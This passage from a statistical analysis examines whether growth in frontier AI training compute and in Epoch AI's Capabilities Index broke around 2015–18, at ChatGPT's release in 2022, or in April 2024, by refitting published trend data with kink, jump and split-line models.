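The result for OpenAI's period is almost the same as OpenAI's own, even though the sample is twice as large. The difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months therefore comes mainly from the longer period, not the additional data.

In the column for all models, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than the doubling time in either part. This can happen only if the two fitted lines do not meet. The first line ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, so the fitted level drops by a factor of 20 at the boundary. The boundary comes just after AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, so the AlphaGo family falls at the end of the earlier period. The two growth rates, 9.5x and 6.3x a year, show a modest slowdown but not the drop between the lines.

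Sevilla and colleagues consider whether a single trend slowed after 2017 or a separate trend of large models began in late 2015. They favour a separate trend, partly because a single trend had failed to predict later models and partly because companies had begun to spend much more on a few projects. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

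Those costs make AlphaGo Zero look exceptional, but they are weaker evidence for a lasting trend, because the later models cost much less and DeepMind made the two most expensive ones. The slow growth within the large-scale group is also hard to interpret. Sevilla and colleagues list a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets and unpublished models as possible causes, but say it might also be noise.

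### Record-setting models with and without AlphaGo

In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues fit trends to record-setting models, though they warn that outliers tend to dominate such trends. When the series includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time for 2015 to 2022 is one year in the text but 8.5 months in the table beside it. The table is probably right, since its fitted line rises from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of 250. Doubling once a year would have produced less than a hundredfold increase over the period.

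Removing the two AlphaGo models raises estimated growth only from 2.7x to 3.0x a year, which is a doubling time of 7.5 months. But the 95% interval for growth shrinks from between 2x and 40x a year to between 2x and 4x. The line also explains 93% of the variation, up from 66%.

Without the two AlphaGo models, the doubling time is 7.5 months, practically the same as the 7.2 months for 2009 to 2016, so the record-setting models show a jump in level around September 2015 but hardly any change in growth rate. This differs from a slowdown in 2017 or 2018, though both descriptions are based on much the same models.

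### Lohn's kinked line

Lohn reached a more confident conclusion in December 2023, using a newer version of the same database and his rule of "at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder". The kinked line had a 32-point advantage in BIC over the straight line. In an endnote, he also uses AIC to put the chance that the straight line is better at one in fifty million.

The endnote does not give the number of models, but the two scores allow an estimate. Odds of one in fifty million correspond to an AIC difference of about 35.5 points. If the kink added two parameters, the gap between 35.5 and 32 implies roughly 40 models. That is a large sample for a frontier study, although it includes many models that were not records.

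The odds are too extreme to take literally, because they ignore any dependence between errors and do not fully account for the search for a break date. The comparison also includes only a straight line and a kinked one, so it can show that the straight line fits badly but not that a kink best describes the change, since a jump might have fitted as well or better.

Lohn does not report a fit that excludes the AlphaGo models, and his rule for including models makes these two especially influential. If AlphaGo Zero counts as a record of about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a model released in the following two years had to use at least 2 × 10²² FLOP to be included.

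Some slowdown from OpenAI's rate was still unavoidable. The line through the twelve OpenAI systems implies a training run of about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by December 2023, about 1,800 times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Lohn estimates that 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $650 million at standard cloud prices, so the implied run would have cost over $400 billion. Lohn was right that developers could hardly continue the trend of the 2010s, but his result does not show how much of that trend was normal growth and how much came from a few exceptional models.

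### Epoch AI's top ten

In 2024, Epoch AI tested how AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero affected the trend. It fitted its top-ten series for 2010 to May 2024, with and without these two models, using a straight line, a line with a kink, and a line with a jump where the slope could also change. It left both models out of its main result because they are game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games.

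| Series | Break model | BIC relative to a straight line | Break date (90% interval) | Growth per year after the break (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo | Kink | −37.9 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| With AlphaGo | Jump | −44.2 | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |
| Without AlphaGo | Kink | −20.9 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
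| Without AlphaGo | Jump | −19.2 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

All four break models beat the straight line in each of the 1,000 resamples. Even the smallest improvement is larger than we would expect from searching for a break date alone, at least if the errors are independent. The growth of frontier compute therefore probably changed during the 2010s, and this conclusion holds whether or not the series includes AlphaGo.

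The two AlphaGo models still account for 17 of the 38 BIC points in favour of a kink. Removing them lowers the approximate Bayes factor from about 170 million to about 35,000. Cross-validation gives the kink much weaker support. The kink reduces the average squared prediction error from 0.74 to 0.63 with AlphaGo included, but only from 0.53 to 0.51 without it. Without AlphaGo, the jump model predicts slightly worse than the straight line.

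Epoch AI found a similar conflict when it fitted trends to Google DeepMind's largest models. BIC strongly favours a break in January 2018, the same month as in the top-ten series, but a straight line better predicts the compute of models left out of the fit. Epoch AI kept the straight line for Google DeepMind.

#### How precise is the date?

With the two AlphaGo models included, the interval for the date of the kink spans only 13 months, and its upper end is the same as the best estimate. Without them, it spans 34 months. The interval is shorter with AlphaGo because almost any resample that contains these two very high points from 2017 has a kink just after them, not because the evidence is better. Epoch AI calls the longer interval an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the appendix.

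The choice between a kink and a jump also affects the estimated date of the break. Suppose there is one model a year from 2010 to 2023, growth is 4.2x a year throughout, and the level jumps tenfold between 2015 and 2016. If we search over yearly dates, the best-fitting kink is in 2018, with growth slowing from 6.0x to 4.3x a year. A straight line through the same points gives 5.4x. These figures are close to Epoch AI's results for 2010 to 2024, although growth in the example never slows. The kinked line climbs steeply to absorb the jump and becomes less steep a couple of years later.

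The slowdown of 2018 may therefore partly reflect the jump of 2015–16. Epoch AI's jump model does not clearly support this reading, since it places the break in mid-2018. Without AlphaGo, however, the model's interval for the break date begins in September 2014, so the data do not rule out a break in 2015–16. Epoch AI says that the date and the growth rates are not robust, and that it is not confident in its interpretation.

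The slowdown would not have been obvious at the time either. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models released between 2010 and June 2020 grew by an average of 6.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 5.9x to 8.0x. More than two years after the estimated break, an analyst who fitted one line to all the data would still have projected growth well above the rate that followed.

#### A stable slope with an unstable date

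Epoch AI repeated the analysis for every top-N rule from N = 5 to N = 20. Average growth from 2010 to 2024 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. For every N, BIC favoured the jump model by 38 to 53 points, and it favoured that model in all resamples. These results are reassuring about the average growth rate and the existence of some kind of break.

The results for different values of N do not show that the break date is stable, because the table contains no break dates. The sixteen series also overlap heavily. A model in the top five is also in every larger set, so changing N never removes the largest outliers. The AlphaGo models appear to be in every series, since the BIC differences are close to the difference for the top ten with AlphaGo.

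The average slope also contains very little information about the date. If models are evenly spread over the period and the trend has one kink, a straight line through all of them has the slope

*w* · (slope before) + (1 − *w*) · (slope after), where *w* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

Here *p* is the share of the period before the kink. Many combinations of dates and slopes give the same average. The table lists four histories for 2010 to May 2024 that all average 5.3x a year.

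| Date of kink | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 7.8x | 4.2x |
| January 2018 | 6.3x | 4.2x |
| January 2020 | 5.7x | 4.2x |
| January 2018 | 4.2x | 7.3x |

In the last history, growth speeds up instead of slowing down. A rule that left the average at 5.3x could still move the break by several years or even reverse its direction.

The same thing happens in the real data when the AlphaGo models are removed. Average growth for 2010 to 2024 changes only from 5.26x to 5.30x a year, because the models are near the middle of the period. But estimated growth after the kink rises from 3.3x to 4.2x a year, and the interval for the kink's date becomes more than twice as long. Epoch AI would have needed to rerun the date search for each N, with and without the outliers, to test the date in the same way as the slope.

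All the intervals for the break date end by June 2020, well before ChatGPT's release. This does not rule out a change in 2022, because each of Epoch AI's fits allowed only one break and would place it at the larger bend around 2018. Epoch AI did not report a test for a second break in the top-ten series.

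## The apparent break of November 2022 in language-model compute

Epoch AI's 2024 study provides only weak evidence that the trend in training compute for notable language models broke in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The best-fitting jump falls in that month, and compute grows 71x a year afterwards, but a straight line has a better BIC. The 71x rate may also depend largely on two very small models.

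The series runs from June 2017, when Google published the Transformer design that most later language models use, to May 2024. It includes models that also process images, such as GPT-4. On a log scale, a straight line fitted to all the models rises 9.5x a year, with a 90% interval of 7.4x to 12.2x.

### The odds against a jump

| Break model | BIC relative to a straight line | Resamples in which it beats the line | Break date (90% interval) | Growth per year after the break (90% interval) |
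|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | +10.5 | 23% | September 2019 (June 2018 to November 2023) | 6.5x (1.5x to 11,223x) |
| Jump | +12.1 | 35% | November 2022 (January 2018 to November 2023) | 71x (3.9x to 9,773x) |

By the BIC approximation, a gap of 12.1 points means odds of about 420 to 1 against the jump. This probably overstates the case against it. The p-value that Epoch AI gives for the jump, 0.075, implies a sample of about 171 models and a BIC penalty for four extra parameters. The jump model adds only three parameters, for the height of the jump, the change in slope and the date. A penalty for three would reduce the gap to 6.9 points and the odds to about 32 to 1.

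The jump is also not significant in a break test. It improves the fit term by about 8.5, but the improvement would have to reach roughly 13.7 to be significant at the 5% level, because Epoch AI searched all dates that left at least ten models on each side. In cross-validation, the jump model predicts omitted language models worse than the straight line, with an average squared error of 3.22 against 2.96.

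The 35% figure overstates the evidence for a jump. Across the resamples, the 90% interval for the BIC gap runs from −10.4 to +10.3, which excludes the gap of 12.1 in the real data. The jump model does better in resamples because they contain repeated language models with identical errors, which an extra line segment can fit closely.

Fitting a kink gives a slowdown in growth in 2019, whereas fitting a jump gives a speed-up in 2022. November 2022 is the best-fitting date for the jump, but many other dates fit almost as well, and the interval for the date covers nearly six of the seven years in the series.

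### Why the later growth rate is so high

If *n* models are evenly spread over *L* years and scatter around their trend with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ · √12 / (*L* · √*n*)

Halving the period after a break doubles this error even if the number of models stays the same, and normally the number falls too. The cross-validation error of the straight line implies that σ is about 1.7 orders of magnitude, because the sample includes small academic models as well as GPT-4. At the average rate of about 24 models a year, growth estimates have the following precision:

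| Period after the break | Models | The 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by this factor to the estimate multiplied by it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 171 | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 73 | 2.4 |
| 18 months | 37 | 12 |
| 1 year | 24 | 100 |
| 6 months | 12 | over 400,000 |

The first row reproduces the interval for the straight line. A break in November 2022 leaves 18 months of data after it, so the growth rate, estimated at 71x a year, could be anywhere from about 6x to more than 800x. The interval in the study is wider still because the date of the break varies between resamples.

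A later edition of Epoch AI's list of notable models shows how individual models can produce such a slope. It contains 63 language models from November 2022 to May 2024, and a straight line fitted to them shows compute growing more than 40x a year. The first is Mogrifier RLSTM, a small DeepMind research model released on 3 November 2022. GPT-3.5, released later that month, used about 19 million times as much compute. Without Mogrifier RLSTM, growth falls to 18x a year. Also removing Fusion in Encoder, a small Samsung model released two weeks after it, lowers growth to less than 12x, close to the 9.5x for the whole period. The 2024 study used an earlier edition of the data, but probably much the same models.

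On this list, the supposed acceleration also begins with a drop. The line through the 63 models starts at about 10²² FLOP, while the seven language models from August to October 2022 used a geometric mean of about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 16 times as much. The mix of large and small models that researchers happened to release around that date explains this sudden fall and rapid recovery better than a race set off by ChatGPT, which would not be expected to begin with a fall in training compute.

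Epoch AI's interval for compute growth in notable models of all kinds from February 2022 to May 2024 is wide, at 1.5x to 11.8x a year, but its upper end is still far below 71x.

### The slowdown of 2020 among the largest language models

Restricting the series to language models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release removes most of the small models. The best-fitting kink is then a slowdown in June 2020, the month after GPT-3's release, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. After the kink, compute grows 5.0x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. If the models are spread evenly over the period, the average growth of 10x a year implies that compute grew roughly 28x a year before the kink.

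The evidence for this slowdown is much stronger than for the jump in 2022. The kink model's BIC is 14.9 points better than the straight line's, which implies odds of about 1,700 to 1 in its favour. The kink model also fits better in 98% of resamples and reduces the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42. A jump model also puts the break in June 2020, but with faster growth afterwards, 6.7x a year.

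Epoch AI suggests that language models started well below the overall frontier and grew quickly until they reached it. The later list supports this account. In October 2018, Google's BERT-Large used about one-thirtieth as much compute as the largest image model of that year. In January 2020, Google's chatbot Meena matched AlphaStar's compute, and GPT-3 then used almost three times as much as either. After that, language models were the frontier, so there was no gap left to close.

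But the start date may exaggerate the slowdown. Google's translation model GNMT, from September 2016, used about 900 times as much compute as the original Transformer, and no later language model on the list exceeded it until July 2019. If the ranking began in June 2017, it left out GNMT and included the first ten models regardless of size, which would make early growth look too fast. Either way, the change happened more than two years before ChatGPT.

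OpenAI's five flagship models look like an exception, with compute growing an estimated 10.9x a year, but that estimate is very imprecise. Epoch AI found growth of 5.3x a year for OpenAI's top models as a whole.

The apparent break in the flagship series around ChatGPT's release depends mainly on the date used for GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 came out in late November 2022, compute grew 2.3x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, then more than 1,200x a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If it came out in March 2022, the date in the capability data, growth from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 8x a year. Growth from GPT-3 directly to GPT-4 was 4.5x a year.

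### Undisclosed training compute after 2022

Researchers began to rely more on outside estimates of training compute around the time of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3 in 2020 but not for GPT-4 in 2023, and Google published it for PaLM in 2022 but not for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Meta still reported it for Llama 3.1 in 2024, but developers have not disclosed it for many of the largest models since 2022.

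Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, describes how Epoch AI estimates training compute. When a developer gives the hardware and training time, Epoch AI uses the same kind of chip-time calculation as OpenAI did in 2018. For example, OpenAI reported that a 2020 image model took about 2,500 days of computing on Nvidia V100 chips. Assuming that the training run used a number format in which the chip's maximum speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that it achieved 30% of that speed, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the run achieved 50% instead, the total would be two-thirds higher, which is a modest error. For GPT-4, even the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports, so Epoch AI classes the estimate as speculative.

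When little is known about the hardware used to train a model, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve. Finally, it combines the estimates from many benchmarks with anything known about the developer's resources.

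If a developer obtains higher scores from the same compute, this method will overestimate the compute, and an acceleration in capability could appear as an acceleration in compute. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so. It also advises excluding these estimates from studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute. An analyst looking for a break in compute should at least check whether the result holds without them, which is possible because the database records the estimation method.

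According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 have a known compute value. If developers of large commercial models are less likely to disclose enough to estimate their compute, the series will understate growth after 2022.

A bias shared by all the later estimates is still the most serious problem for a break test. It can hide a real jump as easily as it can create a false one. For example, if outside estimates are half the true values on average, a doubling of training compute when disclosure stops would not show up.

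### Testing for a break with data to 2025

Epoch AI's later list runs to September 2025, almost three years past ChatGPT's release, so it allows a better test than the 2024 data. From 2020 onwards, 42 models on the list were among the top five language models when they were released. Twenty came out before GPT-3.5, and the other 22 run from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4.

A single straight line through the 42 models rises 4.8x a year. Separate lines rise 4.6x a year before GPT-3.5 and 5.5x a year from GPT-3.5 onwards, and at ChatGPT's release the later line is only 15% below the earlier one. The F statistic for allowing both a jump and a change in slope is 0.2, well below the 5% critical value of 3.2 for a date fixed in advance. These figures show no sign of a break in November 2022.

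There is no sign of a delayed effect of ChatGPT either. The best-fitting kink between its release and the start of 2025 is in the autumn of 2024, with an F statistic of 2.7. This is below 4.1, the critical value for a single date fixed in advance, so the kink is not significant even before accounting for the search over dates.

The test can still miss a fairly large change. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the later growth factor to the earlier one runs from 0.6 to 2.4, so growth could have risen from 4.6x to about 11x a year. The interval for a sudden change in level runs from a two-thirds drop to a 2.3-fold increase.

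The errors are not fully independent, because Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the total for any model built on it. Four of the 20 earlier entries are PaLM and three models derived from it (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM), so PaLM's training run counts four times. Leaving out the three derived models lowers the earlier growth rate from 4.6x to 4.3x a year.

The figures for the newest models have a much larger effect. Only four of the 42 models are from 2025: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4. The next table keeps the same 42 models but changes the compute figures for these four by a factor of two or three.

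| True compute of the four 2025 models | Growth per year from GPT-3.5 onwards | Growth per year since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of the estimate | 3.5x | 4.3x |
| Half the estimate | 4.1x | 4.5x |
| As estimated | 5.5x | 4.8x |
| Twice the estimate | 7.4x | 5.1x |
| Three times the estimate | 8.8x | 5.3x |

Even a compute estimate recorded as "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size can make steady growth after ChatGPT's release look like a slowdown or a near-doubling of the growth factor. It hardly changes the average growth since 2020, because the last few points have less influence on the slope of a longer series.

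If the estimates for all 22 later models were off by the same factor, the later slope would still be 5.5x, but the level would shift at GPT-3.5. For example, if those estimates were all half the true values, there would have been a jump of about 70% at ChatGPT's release that this test could not detect.

### Frontier compute growth as of 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the training compute of frontier language models, defined as those in the top five at release, as a single trend of 5x a year since 2020. A summary of its main findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. For the top ten AI models of all kinds since 2018, Epoch AI estimates 4.2x a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x.

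For all notable models since 2010, the results table accompanying Epoch AI's later list gives compute growth of 4.7x a year, though the page's headline gives 4.4x. The rise from 4.1x in the 2024 study to 4.7x in the table is weak evidence of an acceleration, since the intervals overlap and the dataset changed between the two editions.

There appears to be no published test for a break in training compute since the 2024 study. No title in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* from August 2025 to May 2026 suggests one, nor do the ten newest entries in its *Data Insights*, which run to November 2026. A growth rate of 5x "since 2020" assumes a constant slope, so it can't show whether growth changed in 2022.

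The compute record has fallen behind the trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year gives 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, so Grok 4 was near the low end of the expected range. The same extrapolation gives 2 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026, which is 4 to 16 times Grok 4's compute.

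If no one had trained a larger model by then, the record would have grown only 2.5x a year since GPT-4, compared with 3.9x from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The plateau may be a real slowdown, or the data may be missing a larger model whose developer disclosed too little for an estimate.

The answer also depends on whether "frontier" means the largest models or the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is less than 1.6x growth a year, compared with about 5x for the largest models. A frontier defined by test scores would therefore show training compute growth slowing sharply after GPT-4, with no sign of the acceleration that ChatGPT supposedly caused.

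Epoch AI attributes this slowdown to reasoning models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) as for later training. New methods then made later training far more productive, so a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI therefore concentrated on the later training of a smaller model, and GPT-5 was probably trained with less total compute than GPT-4.5.

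Epoch AI expected compute growth to return towards its old trend once the later stages became a large part of the total, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Growth could slow again when training runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate by using more chips. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Frontier language models would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

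## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the break of April 2024

Test scores give stronger evidence of a break than training compute does, but for a break in 2024 rather than 2022. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Refitting the published scores supports an acceleration in the spring of 2024. It gives less support to the idea that progress had always been slower before then, because the earlier rate averages a steep rise up to GPT-4 with a year in which the highest score hardly changed.

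### How the index works

A single benchmark can track progress for only a short time. Weak models all score close to zero on it, and once strong models all score close to 100%, it can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks of different difficulty, using a method similar to those that let examiners compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

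score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the capability of the AI model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from a score of 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

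Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from 1,324 scores covering 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They left out AI models with three or fewer benchmark scores. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used least squares to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty on large values. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so it does not assume steady progress.

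The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so the fixed scores imply a rise of 17.7 points a year between them. Both releases came after the estimated break, so these two scores largely determine the later rate. The evidence for an acceleration is how much slower the earlier rate is.

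According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the slopes are meaningless on their own, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year to one every 3.9 months.

Even the ratio of two slopes depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. In theory, a gain of 10 points represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. If the true curve had a different shape, a point could represent more improvement at one end than at the other, and steady progress could look like a trend break. Training compute does not have this problem, because an arithmetic operation is the same unit in every year.

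The index also assumes that one number can describe an AI model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. But models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73. Developers can also train models specifically for the skills that benchmarks test, which is a more serious concern for a trend break. If they began to do this more in 2024, the index would have sped up more than general ability did.

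The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. The new fit starts from wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty and gives a probability distribution for each score. The two trend analyses below use scores from before that change.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the break

The standard index begins in 2023. To study the trend, Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021 by accepting older AI models with as few as three benchmark scores, although every model at the frontier had at least four. Only two models from 2019 and 2020 qualified, so Epoch AI did not extend the index further back. The data run to December 2025.

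Epoch AI's search of 5,000 dates for the best-fitting kink in the 17 records, drawn from 149 models, gave these results:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the kink | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
| Points per year before | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.9x | 1.3x to 3.1x |

Epoch AI computed the intervals by resampling the models and rebuilding the frontier each time. The intervals therefore account for uncertainty from which record-holding models happen to be in the sample, but apparently not for errors in the scores.

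The kinked line has a better AIC than a straight line (43.6 against 48.8) and a better BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch AI calculates an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the kink from the AIC difference. The kink had the better AIC in 90% of 2,000 resamples of the 17 records, and the better BIC in about 80%. Epoch AI considers the signal fairly robust, but it did not test a smooth acceleration against the kink in this analysis.

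### Refitting the 17 records

Refitting the published scores reproduces Epoch AI's growth rates and AIC scores, so the same data can be used for further tests. The results in the next few paragraphs are recalculations, not Epoch AI's own figures.

The straight line explains 94.1% of the variation in the record, and adding the kink raises this to 96.5%. The small-sample correction to AIC lowers the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 3.9. The usual formula for the correction also counts the error variance as a parameter, which lowers the ratio to 2.2, weak support for a break.

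An F test looks more favourable to the kink. If the date counts as an ordinary parameter, F is about 4.6 on 2 and 13 degrees of freedom, above the 5% critical value of 3.8, but this ignores the search over 5,000 dates. Correcting for the search with a version of Davies's bound that uses the exact distribution for a short series, instead of the normal approximation, gives a p-value of no more than about 0.04. The kink is therefore still just significant at the 5% level.

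That p-value assumes independent errors of constant size, but their size clearly varies. Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021, is 5.9 points below the kinked line, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 6.5 and 5.3 points above it. These three models are among the five earliest records and account for 76% of the total squared error. The records since early 2024 lie much closer to the line, so a test that uses one error size for the whole series overstates the noise in the later trend.

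One of the 17 records also appears to have the wrong date. The data list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, about four points above GPT-4o, released eleven days earlier. Epoch AI's newer data list the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 127.2 points and the September version at 132.7, so the earlier data probably paired the September version's score with the May date. Without this entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a record in June 2024. A kink on 8 April then gives rates of 8.0 points a year before it and 15.9 after, and its advantage in fit over a straight line is slightly larger than with the entry included, so the error did not create the acceleration.

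GPT-4's score does not explain the break either. The index has a separate entry for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9, almost four points less than the March version. Using the June version instead leaves the rates at 8.3 points a year before the break and 16.0 after it.

### A steep rise, a flat year and another steep rise

The rate of 8.3 points a year before the break does not match any long stretch of the data. The table lists the record holders up to the estimated break date, plus GPT-4 Turbo, which came out one day later.

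| Record holder | Date | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9 to 127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7 to 129.5 |

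From Gopher to GPT-4, the record rose by about 17 points a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, it rose by only about 1.4 points a year. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it rose by 16.6 points a year, about the same as before GPT-4.

Unlike a kinked line, two unconnected lines can represent a pause between two steep rises, because the second can start below the point the first would have reached. They fit best when the break falls in the eleven and a half months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and every date in that interval fits equally well.

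| Fit to the 17 records | Points per year before | Points per year after | Residual sum of squares | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | 236.8 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Kink on 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138.2 | 43.6 | 51.1 |
| Two unconnected lines | 14.6 | 16.0 | 87.0 | 37.8 | 48.2 |

The unconnected lines have the best score on both measures, even with a penalty for the extra parameter. A test for a break is also significant (F = 11.2 on 2 and 13 degrees of freedom), with a p-value of about 0.02 after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 ways to divide the series with at least three records on each side.

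On this reading, the rate of progress barely changed, but the level shifted down. Had the first line continued, the record would have reached about 141 points by the end of February 2024, instead of 127. The series therefore contains a setback of roughly a year, followed by a return to a fast rate. Comparing 2024 and 2025 with the year before correctly shows a large acceleration, but comparing them with 2022 may show none.

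The early rate is very uncertain, however. Four of the five records before the pause come from the same fourteen weeks, so the slope depends mostly on the distance from that cluster to GPT-4. Based only on the scatter of the five records, the 95% interval for the early rate runs from about 1 to 28 points a year, which includes both Epoch AI's 8.3 and the later period's 16.0. Errors in the scores add to the uncertainty. The record rose by 4 points a year between Gopher and GPT-4 if Gopher's score is at the top of its interval and GPT-4's is at the bottom, and by 40 points a year if the positions are reversed.

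### What the scores show about 2022

The interval for Epoch AI's kink begins on 17 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The data are still too thin to rule out a break in that month, because there are no records between March 2022 and March 2023.

A kink at ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 gives growth of 6.8 points a year before and 12.1 after, a speed-up of 1.8x, which is almost the same ratio as at the best date. But F is only 1.0, far below the critical value of 4.6 for a date fixed in advance, so there is very little evidence that growth sped up at that date.

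Two unconnected lines separated at ChatGPT's release do better, with an F of 3.85 against a critical value of 3.81, but they show progress slowing down. The first line rises by 45 points a year, because it uses only the four records from those fourteen weeks, and the second rises by 12.7. Extended to November 2022, the first line would put the record at about 150, a score that no AI model reached until GPT-5. The test result reflects the poor trend line drawn through four early records, so it is not evidence about competition after ChatGPT.

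The disputed release date of GPT-3.5 also affects the estimated rate of progress. With the March 2022 date, the record rose by 7.2 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. With the date in Epoch AI's compute list, 28 November 2022, it rose by 25 points a year between the two. Two Google models, Chinchilla and PaLM, would then also have set records in the spring of 2022. The record would have risen by only 6 points a year from PaLM to GPT-3.5, so progress would appear to quadruple within days of ChatGPT's release.

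Epoch AI reports that its conclusions do not change substantially when it leaves out the data from before 2023. A refit that starts at GPT-4 also shows that progress sped up in early 2024, and the evidence for a kink is much stronger because the noisiest records are gone. With the same trimming rule, the best-fitting kink is in early March 2024, at the edge of the search window, and the rate rises from 1.6 to 16.1 points a year. This tenfold speed-up, however, is far above Epoch AI's interval of 1.3x to 3.1x.

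The slow first segment in this shorter series comes almost entirely from GPT-4. The other 12 records, from Claude 3 Opus to Gemini 3 Pro, lie close to a single line that rises by 16.0 points a year. Extended back to March 2023, that line gives a score of 111.6. GPT-4 scored 14 points more, and even the bottom of its interval is above the line. The same few scores can therefore be described either as slow progress in 2023 or as GPT-4 being far ahead of its time. If GPT-4 was exceptional, other developers spent the flat year catching up, and the acceleration of 2024 began once they had caught up.

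Dropping the early records also makes it impossible to test for a break in 2022, because the shorter series begins after ChatGPT's release and has no earlier rate for comparison.

### The September 2026 version

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with eight more months of data. It separated reasoning models from the rest and fitted an independent line to the records in each group, instead of searching for a break date. The non-reasoning line was fitted to 10 records, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). The reasoning line was fitted to 13, from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14.

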